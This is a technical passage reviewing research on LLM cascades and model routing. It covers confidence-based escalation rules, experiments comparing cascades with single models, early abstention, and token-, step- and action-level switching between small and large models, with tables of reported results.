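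In one baseline, Zhang and colleagues applied a threshold of 0.69 to the small model's average token probability without a calibration map. The system escalated none of the problems in the first set, although 42% of the answers were wrong. The score was somewhat predictive, with an AUROC of 0.64 across all the test sets, but its values were too high for that threshold. An isotonic map fitted on graded answers would have put the scores on a usable scale without retraining the model, so comparing the methods at one fixed threshold makes token probability look worse than it is.

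## When the stronger model improves the answer

Low confidence can indicate that the small model is probably wrong, but not that the large model is right. If both models fail on the same query, the developer pays for two answers and the cascade still returns a wrong one.

### The best rule for two models

Let $a_S(x)$ and $a_L(x)$ be the chances that the small and large models answer query $x$ correctly. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that the best rule is to escalate when

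$$a_L(x) - a_S(x) > c,$$

where $c$ is the cost of calling the large model, expressed as the gain in accuracy that would justify it. The rule in the previous section, based on the value of a right answer, is a special case in which the large model is equally accurate on every query.

Suppose the small model has a 30% chance of answering one query correctly and the large model has a 32% chance. On another query, the chances are 50% and 90%. A confidence threshold escalates the first query before the second, although escalation raises the chance of a correct answer by only 2 percentage points on the first query and by 40 on the second.

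Confidence alone gives the best order if ranking queries by $a_S(x)$ gives the same order as ranking them by $a_S(x) - a_L(x)$. The large model can do worse on queries where the small model is less accurate, as long as its accuracy falls more slowly. Suppose the small model's chance of answering correctly drops by 20 points from one query to a harder one. If the large model's chance drops by 10 points, escalation is worth more on the harder query. If it drops by 30 points, escalation is worth less there, and ranking by confidence puts the two queries in the wrong order.

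A live system can't apply the best rule exactly, because $a_L(x)$ isn't available before it calls the large model. A trained predictor can estimate the difference from the small model's output. This predictor is like the learned rule of Gupta and colleagues, but its target is −1 instead of 0 when only the small model was right.

### Specialist models, noisy labels and changed data

Jitkrittum and colleagues tested such predictors on image classifiers in three situations where confidence alone does badly.

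In the first case, the larger network was a dog specialist, trained on every dog picture in ImageNet, a large image collection, but on only 2% or 4% of the other pictures. The smaller network was trained on all the pictures. A confidence threshold sent the larger network many non-dog pictures, which it classified worse than the smaller network did. The trained predictor learned to send mostly dog pictures. When both networks were trained on all the pictures, the predictor did almost no better than the confidence threshold. A large language model tuned for programming could cause the same problem in a cascade that also handles legal questions.

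The next experiment used random labels for the training pictures in 10 or 25 of the 100 categories of another collection, CIFAR-100. Neither network could do better than chance on those categories. The smaller network's confidence was low there, so many of the pictures that the threshold sent to the larger network were ones that it couldn't classify either. The predictor learned not to send those pictures.

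In the third test, some categories had 500 training pictures and others only 50, while the test set had the same number from every category. The larger network did better on the rare categories, and the predictor could send pictures from those categories to it.

A trained predictor can overfit. When the dog specialist was also trained on 8% of the other pictures, its advantage was harder to predict, and even a predictor with two small hidden layers fitted its training data well but did poorly on new pictures.

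Ambiguous labels affect language models too. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) used language models to judge whether students had explained a mathematical idea correctly. Three experts made the same 2,100 judgments and disagreed on 10% of them. Claude Haiku 4.5's stated confidence averaged 0.91 where the experts agreed and 0.83 where they didn't. A cascade would tend to escalate the disputed cases first, even though there may be no clear right answer for a stronger model to find.

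Burleigh's results are also a reason to check that the more expensive model is more accurate. Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with the expert majority on 91.7% of judgments, Claude Opus 4.6 on 92.9% and GPT-5.4 on 91.0%. Escalating from Haiku to GPT-5.4 at random would have cost more without improving accuracy.

### Two-model cascades against single models

Bouchard compared cascades with single models on five benchmarks, including SimpleQA (short factual questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems). The eight models ranged from Llama 3.1-8B to GPT-4o, and six date from 2024. For each of 500 budgets, Bouchard used half the queries to find the most accurate single model and the most accurate cascade of at most two models, then tested both on the other half. The results are averages over 50 random splits.

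Bouchard repeated this with nine scores. Five come directly from token probabilities. The other four come from predictors trained on either those five scores or an embedding of the query and answer. Two predict whether the current model is right, and two predict the benefit of moving to the next model, the target that Jitkrittum and colleagues used. The table shows the gain in percentage points over the best single model. The last column is the unweighted average of the five benchmarks.

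| Score | MMLU | TriviaQA | MATH | SimpleQA | LiveCodeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 3.9 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Highest token entropy | 3.6 | 6.4 | 2.5 | 7.0 | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Mean margin | 3.9 | 5.3 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 7.1 | 5.4 |
| Lowest token probability | 3.5 | 6.5 | 2.3 | 7.1 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| Geometric mean probability | 3.9 | 6.0 | 2.8 | 7.7 | 6.6 | 5.4 |
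| Predicted correctness, from token scores | 3.9 | 6.6 | 2.4 | 7.5 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Predicted correctness, from embeddings | 2.3 | 5.3 | 2.1 | 6.2 | 4.7 | 4.1 |
| Predicted benefit, from token scores | 3.9 | 6.6 | 3.0 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| Predicted benefit, from embeddings | 2.3 | 7.2 | 3.5 | 7.6 | 7.3 | 5.6 |

Every score produced a gain, from 2.1 to 8.2 points. Scores that average over all tokens did about as well as the best trained predictors, so a developer loses little by starting with an averaged score. Scores based on the least certain token did better on TriviaQA, where answers are short, and worse on the other four benchmarks. On every benchmark except MMLU, embedding-based predictors trained to predict the benefit of escalation did much better than those trained to predict correctness.

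Not all of these gains come from the confidence score. Bouchard gave single models and cascades the same budget, but the cascades spent more of it. A single model leaves money unused whenever the next better model is slightly too expensive, while a cascade can spend the remainder by escalating a few more queries. With mean token entropy, the cascades' extra spending was 35% to 60% of the budget, depending on the benchmark. Even escalating queries at random could have improved accuracy with some of that money.

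### The gain over random escalation

To isolate the score's contribution, Bouchard derived a formula for how much more accurate a cascade is than one that escalates the same share of queries at random. The formula averages this gain over all escalation rates from 0 to 100%:

$$\text{average gain} = a_S(1-a_S)\left(A_S - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) - a_L(1-a_L)\left(A_L - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

Here $a_S$ and $a_L$ are the overall accuracies of the small and large models. $A_S$ is the AUROC of the small model's confidence score for predicting whether the small model is right. $A_L$ is the AUROC of *the same score* for predicting whether the large model is right.

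The formula follows from counting how often each query gets escalated. Each query has a position $r$ between 0 and 1, ordered from least to most confident. A query at position 0.2 is escalated at every rate above 20%, or 80% of all rates. Random escalation would include it half the time, averaged over all rates. Using the score therefore escalates that query 30 percentage points more often than chance, and in general the difference is $\tfrac12 - r$.

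Escalating one more query to the large model adds accuracy if only the large model is right, loses accuracy if only the small model is right, and otherwise changes nothing. Averaged over all queries, the gain depends on where each model's right answers fall in the confidence ranking. The more the small model's right answers cluster at the confident end, the larger the gain, because the cascade keeps those answers. The gain shrinks as more of the large model's right answers cluster there, because the cascade rarely calls the large model on those queries.

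AUROC measures this clustering. The average position of a model's right answers minus the average position of its wrong ones equals AUROC minus one half. Multiplying this difference by the accuracy and the error rate accounts for how many right and wrong answers there are.

Suppose the small model is 70% accurate with an AUROC of 0.75, and the large model is 85% accurate with an AUROC of 0.70 for the same score. The average gain is

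$$0.70 \times 0.30 \times 0.25 - 0.85 \times 0.15 \times 0.20 = 0.0525 - 0.0255 = 0.027,$$

or 2.7 percentage points. If the score carried no information about the large model's correctness, $A_L$ would be 0.5 and the gain would be 5.25 points. Nearly half of the score's potential value disappears because both models tend to fail on the same queries.

The gain can even be negative. Suppose the two accuracies are the same as before, but the 15% of queries that the large model gets wrong are the ones on which the small model is least confident. The small model also gets all of these wrong, and its other errors, another 15% of queries, are spread randomly through the rest of the ranking. The score's AUROC is still 0.75 for the small model's correctness, but it is 1 for the large model's. The average gain is 5.25 − 6.375, or about −1.1 points. Escalating the 15% of queries with the lowest scores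 corrects no errors, while escalating a random 15% raises accuracy by 2.25 points.

A very weak small model causes a similar problem. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.1-8B answered 4.4% of questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 38.2%. A score with an AUROC of 0.6 for GPT-4o's correctness loses 2.4 points through the second term, while even perfect detection of Llama's errors could add only 2.1 points. Llama gets nearly every question wrong, so its errors are easy to find, but finding them helps little. The queries worth escalating are the ones GPT-4o can answer, and if confidence is higher on those, escalating the least confident queries first tends to leave them until last.

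The formula compares cascades at equal escalation rates, but their costs may differ. The gain still has to justify the cost of the extra small-model answers that random routing avoids, as in the UCCI example.

### Scores that track shared difficulty

Bouchard used simulated scores to test how much shared difficulty matters. The first kind combined noise with whether the model had answered each question correctly. The second kind also included the share of the other seven models that got the question wrong. Bouchard adjusted both to an AUROC of 0.9 for the model's own correctness, so they were equally good at detecting its errors.

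The table shows the average gain over random escalation, in percentage points, for the two-model cascades that Bouchard's search selected. The last column uses the largest weight on shared difficulty that still allowed an AUROC of 0.9.

| Benchmark | Real score (mean token entropy) | Simulated, own errors only | Simulated, mostly shared difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2.3 | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| TriviaQA | 2.6 | 4.4 | 2.0 |
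| MATH | 0.3 | 2.9 | −0.7 |
| SimpleQA | 1.2 | 3.5 | −1.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 2.1 | 5.3 | −0.1 |

Adding shared difficulty removed more than half the gain on every benchmark, and on three the cascade did worse than random escalation. A question that all eight models get wrong receives one of the lowest scores, so the cascade escalates it early and gets another wrong answer. The selected pairs of models differ between columns and the simulation used one random draw, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

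Escalating by the real scores beat escalating at random on all five benchmarks, but only by 0.3 points on MATH, where the full gain over a single model was 2.8 points. The two figures average over different things and can't simply be subtracted, but they suggest that most of the benefit on MATH came from mixing two models and little from choosing which questions to escalate.

Bouchard also measured how well low confidence predicts that escalation will turn a wrong answer into a right one. Averaged over many pairs of models, the AUROC for mean token entropy was 0.76 on TriviaQA and 0.68 on MMLU, but only 0.57 on LiveCodeBench, 0.55 on MATH and 0.49 on SimpleQA. Mean token entropy was better at detecting the small model's errors, with an AUROC of 0.70 on SimpleQA and 0.78 on LiveCodeBench in the selected cascades.

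*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) gives an example from a different task, in which models grade other models' responses. The signal was how much a cheap grader's scores varied across repeated gradings of the same response. This variation predicted the cheap grader's mistakes only weakly (AUROC 0.60) and correlated with the expensive grader's own variation (0.42). The paper tested three ways of using the signal to bring in the expensive grader and recommends none of them.

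When two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this happened more often between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. So if a large model repeats the small model's answer after an escalation, their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right than agreement between two independent experts would be.

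These agreement rates cover only questions that the models got wrong, so they don't show how often escalation would help. In the Colombian test, the best model was right on 90.5% of questions, but at least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4%. At least one other model was therefore right on most of the questions that the best one missed, though a majority vote scored only 84.3%. Anyone choosing a large model should measure how many of the small model's errors each candidate corrects, as well as its overall accuracy. A candidate from a different developer than the small model's might correct more of them.

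### Cascades with more than two models

A longer cascade can send a query to a medium-sized model before the most expensive one. Bouchard compared cascades of up to three, four or five models with the best two-model cascades, using each of the nine scores on each of the five benchmarks. In 118 of the 135 comparisons, the longer cascades did no better on average. The largest gain was 0.43 points, on TriviaQA.

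One reason is overfitting. The search could always keep a two-model cascade, so allowing more models never lowered accuracy on the queries used for the search. With mean token entropy, the search chose three-model cascades for 8% to 89% of budgets, depending on the benchmark, but the improvements mostly disappeared on new queries. The apparent gain from a third model shrank from 0.3 to 1.3 points with about 50 to 100 graded queries, to 0.01 to 0.45 points with about 500 to 1,000.

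The potential gain from a third model was also small. When Bouchard chose and tested cascades on the same queries, which removes the penalty for overfitting, the gain was at most 0.9 points at any budget. Rearranging the prices of the six models between the cheapest and the most expensive changed the gain substantially only on TriviaQA.

Better scores could make a third model worthwhile. In simulations where the scores had an AUROC of 0.9 and reflected only each model's own errors, adding a third model gained 0.4 to 1.1 points on four of the five benchmarks. The gains disappeared when the scores mostly reflected how hard a query was for all the models. In that case, nearly all the queries that reach the second model are hard, so its scores vary less and are worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

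A developer who uses several models can set the thresholds by comparing how much accuracy each one adds per dollar. At the best settings, escalating slightly more queries adds the same accuracy per dollar at every threshold. If the first threshold adds more than the second, the developer should escalate more queries at the first and fewer at the second. On new queries, a search based on this principle came within 0.12 points of an exhaustive search.

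### Giving up early or asking a person

If neither model is likely to be right, the system can return the small model's answer, decline to answer, or pass the query to a person. To choose between these, it needs a penalty for each outcome. In this invented example, the penalties are 1 for a wrong answer, 0.40 for declining and 0.05 for calling the large model. The last three columns show the expected penalty for each choice.

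| Small model's confidence | Small model right | Large model right | Accept | Escalate | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 10% of queries | 5% | 8% | 0.95 | 0.97 | **0.40** |
| Next 20% | 30% | 70% | 0.70 | **0.35** | 0.40 |
| Next 30% | 70% | 88% | 0.30 | **0.17** | 0.40 |
| Highest 40% | 95% | 96% | **0.05** | 0.09 | 0.40 |

The cheapest policy sets two thresholds on the small model's confidence. It declines to answer queries below the lower threshold, sends those between the two to the stronger model, and accepts the small model's answer above the upper one.

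Even a system that must answer every query benefits from not escalating those the stronger model would probably also get wrong. Suppose the budget covers escalating 20% of queries. Escalating the 20% with the lowest confidence raises accuracy by 4.3 points, nearly all of it from the more confident half of that group. Skipping the 10% with the lowest confidence and escalating the next 20% raises accuracy by 8 points with the same number of calls.

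Many cascades won't need the lower threshold. Bouchard found that the benefit of escalation mostly fell as confidence rose, and for the typical pair of models there was no large drop at low confidence. Pishehvar and colleagues argue instead that escalation helps most at medium difficulty, because the small model can handle easy queries and both models fail on the hardest. A developer can check which pattern applies by grading both models on the same queries and comparing their accuracy in each confidence band, as in the table.

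In *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention*, Zellinger, Liu and Thomson (2025) tested the two-threshold policy on six benchmarks with 16 model pairs from the Llama, GPT-4o and Qwen families. For multiple-choice questions, the score was the highest probability among the option labels. For written answers, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Y" as the score. They compared cascades in which either model could decline to answer with cascades in which only the large model could.

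Letting the small model decline to answer mainly saves money by giving up some right answers. It cut costs by an average of 13.0% and the error rate by 5.0%, while the share of unanswered queries rose by 4.1 percentage points. The 5.0% is a relative reduction, from about 13.7% of queries to 13.0%. In every hundred queries, 4.1 more go unanswered and only 0.7 fewer get a wrong answer, so about 3.4 fewer get a right one.

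Whether early abstention is worthwhile depends on the application. Zellinger and colleagues combined errors, cost and unanswered queries into a single penalty, and varied the weights on cost and unanswered queries. Early abstention reduced the penalty by 2.2% on average, with most of the benefit when the weight on cost was high and the weight on unanswered queries was low. It reduced the penalty by 7.3% on XSum, a summarisation benchmark, but increased it by 2.0% on TriviaQA.

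When both models lack a fact, the system can search a reference source instead of declining to answer. Pishehvar and colleagues stopped testing escalation scores on PopQA because neither model had learned enough about its obscure subjects. A search would probably help more on such questions than calling a larger model that also lacks the answer.

If a person handles the hard cases instead of the large model, their accuracy and cost can replace the large model's in the cost table. The developer should measure that accuracy too, since cases that are hard for a model may also be hard for people. In Burleigh's study, the experts took longer on the judgments where the models were less confident, and disagreed on more of them.

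Some systems let the model decide when to ask for help. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that models differ widely in how sure they need to be before acting alone. The implied thresholds of GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini were 38 percentage points apart, and those of two Qwen3.5 models were 25 points apart. Replacing one model with another from the same family could therefore change how many queries reach a person, even with the same instructions. Telling the models how serious each kind of mistake is, and letting them reason at length, brought their decisions close to the best possible.

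## Switching models part-way through an answer

A cascade that scores only finished answers runs the small model to the end, even if it went wrong in the first line. It then has the large model write everything again, including the parts that were already right. Switching part-way through can avoid both kinds of wasted computation if the difficulty lies in a few places, as it often does. *R2R* (Fu, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with a 32-billion-parameter one over 7.6 million tokens written by the larger model. Given the same prefix, the two models chose different next tokens only 10.8% of the time. Yet on their own, the small model solved 12% of a set of AIME competition problems and the large one 57%.

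A system can escalate a single token, a reasoning step or an agent's action to a larger model. With smaller units, the large model writes less but there are more handovers, and at each one the model taking over has to read everything added since it last ran. The operator also has to keep both models ready. Switching at single tokens requires control over how both models generate text, so in practice it suits open-weight models that share a tokeniser. Escalating whole actions can work through ordinary requests to a hosted model, but the large model then writes the easy text as well as the hard part.

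### Token-level Chow's rule and speculative cascades

Chow's rule works for single tokens as well as for whole answers. Before each token, the system checks the small model's highest next-token probability. If that probability is below the threshold, the large model writes that one token, and then the small model resumes.

Narasimhan and colleagues found this slow, because the large model has to run once for every token it writes. In their alternative, the *speculative cascade*, the small model drafts several tokens (five in the main tests) and the large model computes its probabilities for all of them in parallel. At each position, a rule selects which model's distribution the output should follow. The drafted token stays if the rule selects the small model's distribution; otherwise, it has to pass the acceptance test of speculative decoding.

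The rule can now use both models' probabilities, which an ordinary cascade can't do before it has paid for the large model. One version keeps a drafted token $v$ if the large model gives it a high enough probability $p(v)$ compared with its own favourite:

$$p(v) \ge (1-\alpha)\,\max_{v'} p(v').$$

In the Australian example, the large model gives Canberra 0.93 and Sydney 0.05. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the cut-off is 0.465, so only "Canberra" passes. The small model drafts "Canberra" 60% of the time, and the other 40% of the time the output follows the large model's distribution. The probability of "Canberra" is therefore 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.93 = 0.97, which is higher than either model gives it alone.

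Narasimhan and colleagues fine-tuned a small T5 model with 77 million parameters and a large one with 3 billion for translation and two summarisation tasks. The next table shows each method's speed relative to the large model alone when the method matched that model's quality. A value below 1 means the method was slower.

| Method | Translation | XSum summaries | CNN/DailyMail summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
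| Whole-answer cascade | 2.46 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Token-level Chow's rule, one token at a time | 1.46 | 0.82 | 1.51 |
| Speculative cascade with Chow's rule | 2.01 | 1.28 | 1.97 |
| Speculative cascade with the rule above | 2.50 | 1.40 | 1.89 |

The second and third methods are designed to produce the same output distribution, so the difference between them comes from running the large model in parallel. The whole-answer cascade did nearly as well as the best method on translation but didn't help with summaries.

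The rule above also produced much better translations than the others at the large model's speed, with a BLEU score (overlap with a reference translation) of 22.7, compared with 18.1 for the next best. Some of that gain probably has little to do with escalation, because the rule blocks unlikely tokens much as a lower temperature would. The models sampled at a temperature of 1, and the rule's advantage shrank at lower temperatures.

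Speculative cascades save time rather than computation, because the large model still processes every drafted token. They therefore help a developer who needs quick answers much more than one who pays for the large model's computation. They also depend on the two models agreeing, and the models can agree less often as an answer gets longer.

### R-Stitch

*R-Stitch* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that switches between a small and a large model based on the entropy of the next-token distribution, divided by its maximum possible value so that it runs from 0 to 1. The small model writes until its entropy rises above a threshold. The system then discards the small model's latest token and the large model writes a replacement. The large model continues until its own entropy falls to the threshold or below, when the small model takes over again.

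The thresholds are strict. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a threshold of 0.02 is about 0.24 nats, roughly the entropy of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 0.94 and 0.06. The small model still generates most of the text, because most of its tokens had an entropy of zero.

To test whether entropy identifies the right places to switch models, the researchers looked for *harmful tokens*. In a problem that only the large model solved, the harmful token is the first small-model token that, once in the prefix, made the large model get the answer wrong. Entropy just before these tokens was higher than average. Routing by entropy also beat routing tokens at random.

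The main tests paired a 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained to reason briefly, with models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on five mathematics benchmarks. The abstract reports peak speed-ups of 3.00, 3.85 and 4.10 times with accuracy comparable to the large model's. All three come from tests that cut answers off at about 8,000 tokens. Doubling the limit changes the picture, as these results on AMC competition problems show for a threshold of 0.02:

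| Large model | Token limit | Large model alone | R-Stitch | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | 8,000 | 68.7% | 69.9% | 2.4 |
| 14 billion | 16,000 | 86.8% | 66.3% | 2.9 |
| 32 billion | 8,000 | 60.2% | 68.7% | 2.5 |
| 32 billion | 16,000 | 88.0% | 81.9% | 2.5 |

At the lower limit, the large model often ran out of tokens before it reached an answer. R-Stitch avoided this by writing shorter solutions, which Chen and colleagues give as the reason for its gains in accuracy. When the large model had enough tokens to finish, it was clearly better. A threshold of 0.001 lost less accuracy but gave smaller speed-ups, of 1.1 to 2.8 times for the 32-billion-parameter model at the higher limit.

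Shorter solutions also explain much of the speed. In another test with Qwen3-8B as the large model, R-Stitch was 4.35 times as fast on MATH problems. It wrote about 36% as many tokens and took about 63% as long per token, but accuracy fell from 94.4% to 89.6%. It therefore makes sense to also compare R-Stitch with a large model told or trained to reason more briefly.

The savings were smaller for programming. At the strictest threshold, average accuracy with the 14-billion-parameter model fell from 70.1% to 62.4% for a speed-up of only 1.17 times.

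### Training a router for harmless uncertainty

A model can be unsure which of two tokens to write even when the choice doesn't affect its reasoning. Fu and colleagues sorted the tokens on which their two models differed into *neutral* differences, such as "let's" and "let us", and *divergent* ones, which change the reasoning. To label each difference, they had the large model finish the sentence from each token, and a third model judged whether the two sentences differed meaningfully. Only 46% of the differences were divergent, or 4.9% of all tokens.

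One of their examples asks for a calculation involving 9999². The large model begins "Let's think step by step", then writes that 9999² is hard and that it should rewrite the expression. The small model would immediately start writing digits. The next table follows this example token by token, with invented probabilities. It treats "9999²" and "rewrite" as single tokens and leaves out "step by step". Token-level Chow's rule has a threshold of 0.70, and the three tokens that fall below it are also above R-Stitch's entropy threshold. The large model has low confidence only when it writes "hard".

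| Small model's choice | Its probability | Large model's choice | Writer under Chow's rule | Writer under R-Stitch | Writer under a perfect R2R router |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let | 0.98 | Let | small | small | small |
| us | 0.55 | 's | **large** | **large** | small |
| think | 0.97 | think | small | small | small |
| 9999² | 0.95 | 9999² | small | small | small |
| is | 0.93 | is | small | small | small |
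| 99 | 0.50 | hard | **large** | **large** | **large** |
| , | 0.96 | , | small | **large** | small |
| rewrite | 0.60 | rewrite | **large** | **large** | small |
| it | 0.97 | it | small | small | small |

Chow's rule calls the large model three times, but only the call at "hard" changes the reasoning, so a perfect router would make only that one. At "us" the two models differ only in wording, and at "rewrite" they make the same choice. R-Stitch makes the same three handovers, but the large model also writes the comma because it was uncertain at "hard" and kept control for one more token.

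R2R's router is a network of 56 million parameters that estimates whether the small model's token is divergent. Its inputs are the small model's 100 highest logits, its internal state and the token itself. Entropy was 3.8 times as high on average at divergent tokens as at others, so token probabilities help identify divergent tokens but aren't enough on their own. When the router calls the large model, the large model writes one token and the small model then resumes.

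With the 1.5- and 32-billion-parameter models, R2R gave these results:

| Benchmark | Small model | R2R | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 12% | 55% | 57% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 9% | 39% | 45% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 8% | 44% | 46% |

The large model wrote only 11% to 15% of the tokens. In a separate test, the researchers trained the router to call the large model for every token on which the models differed. Accuracy on AIME dropped to 40%, although the large model wrote slightly more of the text. The router used its calls on harmless differences and missed some that mattered.

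The reported speed-up of 2.8 times is in tokens per second. R2R's solutions were longer than the large model's, so the time per problem fell by less, from 498 seconds to 218. EAGLE-2, a form of speculative decoding, took 244 seconds and is designed to keep the large model's output distribution. R2R is therefore only slightly faster than that safer option when serving one user at a time.

A better router could save more computation. When Fu and colleagues used the labelling procedure to choose the model for each token, the system solved 16 of 17 AIME problems that the large model could solve, and the large model wrote 3% of the text. That procedure is far too slow for real use because it runs the large model at every token.

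*CITER* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a router on how each choice of model affects the final answer. The router is trained to prefer the small model if it predicts the correct next token in a training example, and the large model if only the large model does. If both miss, the system writes the small model's token, finishes the answer with the current router and checks whether the result is right. At run time, the router picks a model before each token, so the large model may write one token or several in a row.

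The tests used Qwen2 models of 1.5 and 72 billion parameters on multiple-choice and mathematics questions. CITER matched the accuracy of Co-LLM, an earlier token-level router, with up to 27% less computation. The full method, which finishes the answer when both models get the next token wrong, used up to 42% less computation than a version that always favoured the small model in those cases, at the same accuracy. These are the largest savings measured, so typical savings are smaller.

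### Deciding between reasoning steps

*Confidence-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes STEER, which switches models only at blank lines between reasoning steps. It scores each step by averaging the highest logit at each token. In mathematics, it averages over only the tokens in mathematical expressions.

The system fits two bell curves to the scores of all the questions that have reached the same step, one for confident steps and one for unconfident ones. It calculates the probability that a given step belongs to the confident group. If this is below a threshold, the large model writes the next step. After each step by the large model, the system uses that model's own score to decide whether to return control to the smaller model.

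The paper reports up to 20% higher accuracy on AIME with 48% less computation than the large model alone. The 20% is relative. With Qwen2.5-Math, accuracy rose from 8.3% to 10.0%, which is two more problems out of 120. With Gemma 3, accuracy fell from 17.5% to 15.8% on the same problems, and computation fell by only 9%.

Averages over several benchmarks are more informative. The last column shows the accuracy when each whole query is sent at random to one of the two models, with the same total computation.

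| Models and tasks | Small model | Large model | STEER | STEER's computation, relative to the large model | Random routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B and 12B), mathematics | 36.2% | 44.9% | 44.9% | 82% | 42.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math (1.5B and 7B), mathematics | 35.3% | 38.7% | 39.3% | 62% | 37.1% |
| Gemma 3 (4B and 12B), other reasoning | 47.8% | 63.4% | 58.0% | 69% | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5B and 7B), other reasoning | 27.9% | 54.0% | 45.5% | 70% | 44.3% |

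STEER beat random routing by 1 to 3 points in every row. Lee and colleagues tried several thresholds for each method and chose the best one, so the gain on new questions could be smaller.

STEER uses logits, which limits where it can run. Adding the same constant to every logit raises the highest one but leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a developer can't recover the highest logit from the log-probabilities that a hosted service returns. Lee and colleagues found that the highest logit worked better than the highest probability or entropy, mainly when the system escalated many steps. *Policy-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Effective Reasoning* (2026) reports mixed results with hosted models and suggests that raw log-probabilities may be less informative for mathematical reasoning. It also criticises STEER for judging each step separately, and trains a routing policy that accounts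 for the earlier steps and the likely value of calling the large model later.

In *RelayGen*, Song, Kim and Kim (2026) start with the large model and hand the easy parts to the small one. They measured the large model's margin after words such as "thus", "so" and "wait", and picked the words after which it tended to be unusually confident. For Qwen3-32B, these included "thus" but not "so". When the large model writes one of the chosen words, the small model finishes the sentence and then returns control. The small model also writes the whole final answer after the reasoning ends.

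Letting a weak model write the final answer seems to add little risk when a stronger model has done the reasoning. Song and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B the finished reasoning of Qwen3-32B on 728 problems, and it gave the same answer as the large model on 727. This fits the earlier finding that a final answer mostly repeats the conclusion already reached in the reasoning.

With Qwen3 models of 32 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, RelayGen scored 68.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 70.0% for the large model and 62.5% for R2R. With the DeepSeek models that R2R originally used, RelayGen scored 50.0% and R2R 52.5%. RelayGen needs no trained router. Combined with speculative decoding, it made generation up to 2.2 times as fast.

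### Escalating an agent's actions

An agent works in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) tests escalation on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and on a grid-world game. At each turn, the small model first writes its reasoning and then names an action in a separate call. If the action's uncertainty is above a threshold, the large model reasons from scratch and chooses the action instead. The small model resumes at the next turn.

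To decide which text to score, they ran Qwen3-80B on 100 ALFWorld tasks and had GPT-5.2 label each of the 2,411 turns as sensible or mistaken. The table gives each score's AUROC for detecting mistakes.

| Score | Computed on the action | Computed on the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.710 | 0.596 |
| Mean log-probability | 0.684 | 0.616 |
| Sum of log-probabilities | 0.704 | 0.682 |

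Piatrashyn and colleagues say this is expected, because uncertainty in free-form reasoning is known to be hard to measure. An action such as "open drawer 2" is short, and nearly every token in it expresses the decision, whereas an average over the reasoning mostly reflects ordinary wording. Summing over the tokens instead of averaging almost closes the gap, perhaps because the sum also reflects how long the model reasoned. The result may not hold for single-answer questions, where the entropy of the reasoning sometimes predicts errors better than the entropy of the answer.

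The researchers set the threshold to allow about five calls to the large model per task, or roughly 15% of turns. With Qwen3-80B as the small model and GPT-5.2 as the large one, 400 ALFWorld tasks gave these results:

| System | Success rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 68.3% | $9.22 |
| Random escalation | 77.0% | $14.15 |
| Escalation by mean log-probability | 80.8% | $16.25 |
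| Large model alone | 78.3% | $45.21 |

Most of the improvement came from calling GPT-5.2 at all. Random calls added 8.7 points, and choosing the calls by confidence added another 3.8. The 3.8-point gain is small compared with the statistical uncertainty, but choosing by mean log-probability did better than calling at random for every pair of models and in both environments.

Confidence-based escalation cost more than random escalation because the calls came later. The small model's confidence fell as a failing attempt went on, so GPT-5.2 had to process a long history by the time it was called. Late calls may also help less, because an agent can't always undo its earlier actions. A developer could test a lower threshold for the first few turns, when calls cost less and more of the task remains.

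The operator should also set the threshold using runs with escalation switched on. Piatrashyn and colleagues chose theirs from runs of the small model alone, but each action by the large model changes the small model's later inputs, and so its scores. They report that this had little effect on the number of calls.

### What switching costs on a server

Most published speed-ups for token-level switching were measured while serving one request at a time, which is all R-Stitch's software could do. A commercial server handles many requests in a *batch*, where one run of the model adds a token to each request. This is much more efficient than running them separately.

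*TokenRouter* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that switching breaks up batches of requests. If all requests advance together, those using the small model have to wait at each token for those using the large one. If each model runs at its own pace, a request that switches usually arrives while the other model is busy. The request then has to wait for the next run, which may serve only one or two requests.

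TokenRouter, their serving system, runs each model separately and adds two remedies. When a request moves to the other model, the server keeps the first model's stored computation (the *key-value cache*), so that model has to process only the new tokens when the request returns. The large model also waits until a set number of requests have arrived before it runs. For example, if requests arrive 5 milliseconds apart and a run takes 40 milliseconds, starting when the first request arrives would delay the second by 35 milliseconds, whereas waiting 5 milliseconds lets both share a run. TokenRouter calculates the best number of requests to wait for from the traffic, the escalation rate and the speed of each model.

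TokenRouter produced 2 to 64 times as many tokens per second as existing implementations of five routing algorithms, including R2R, CITER and R-Stitch. These gains reflect the inefficiency of the earlier software. Switching may still cost more than serving the large model alone, which already uses full batches, so a developer would need to compare the two at the expected traffic.

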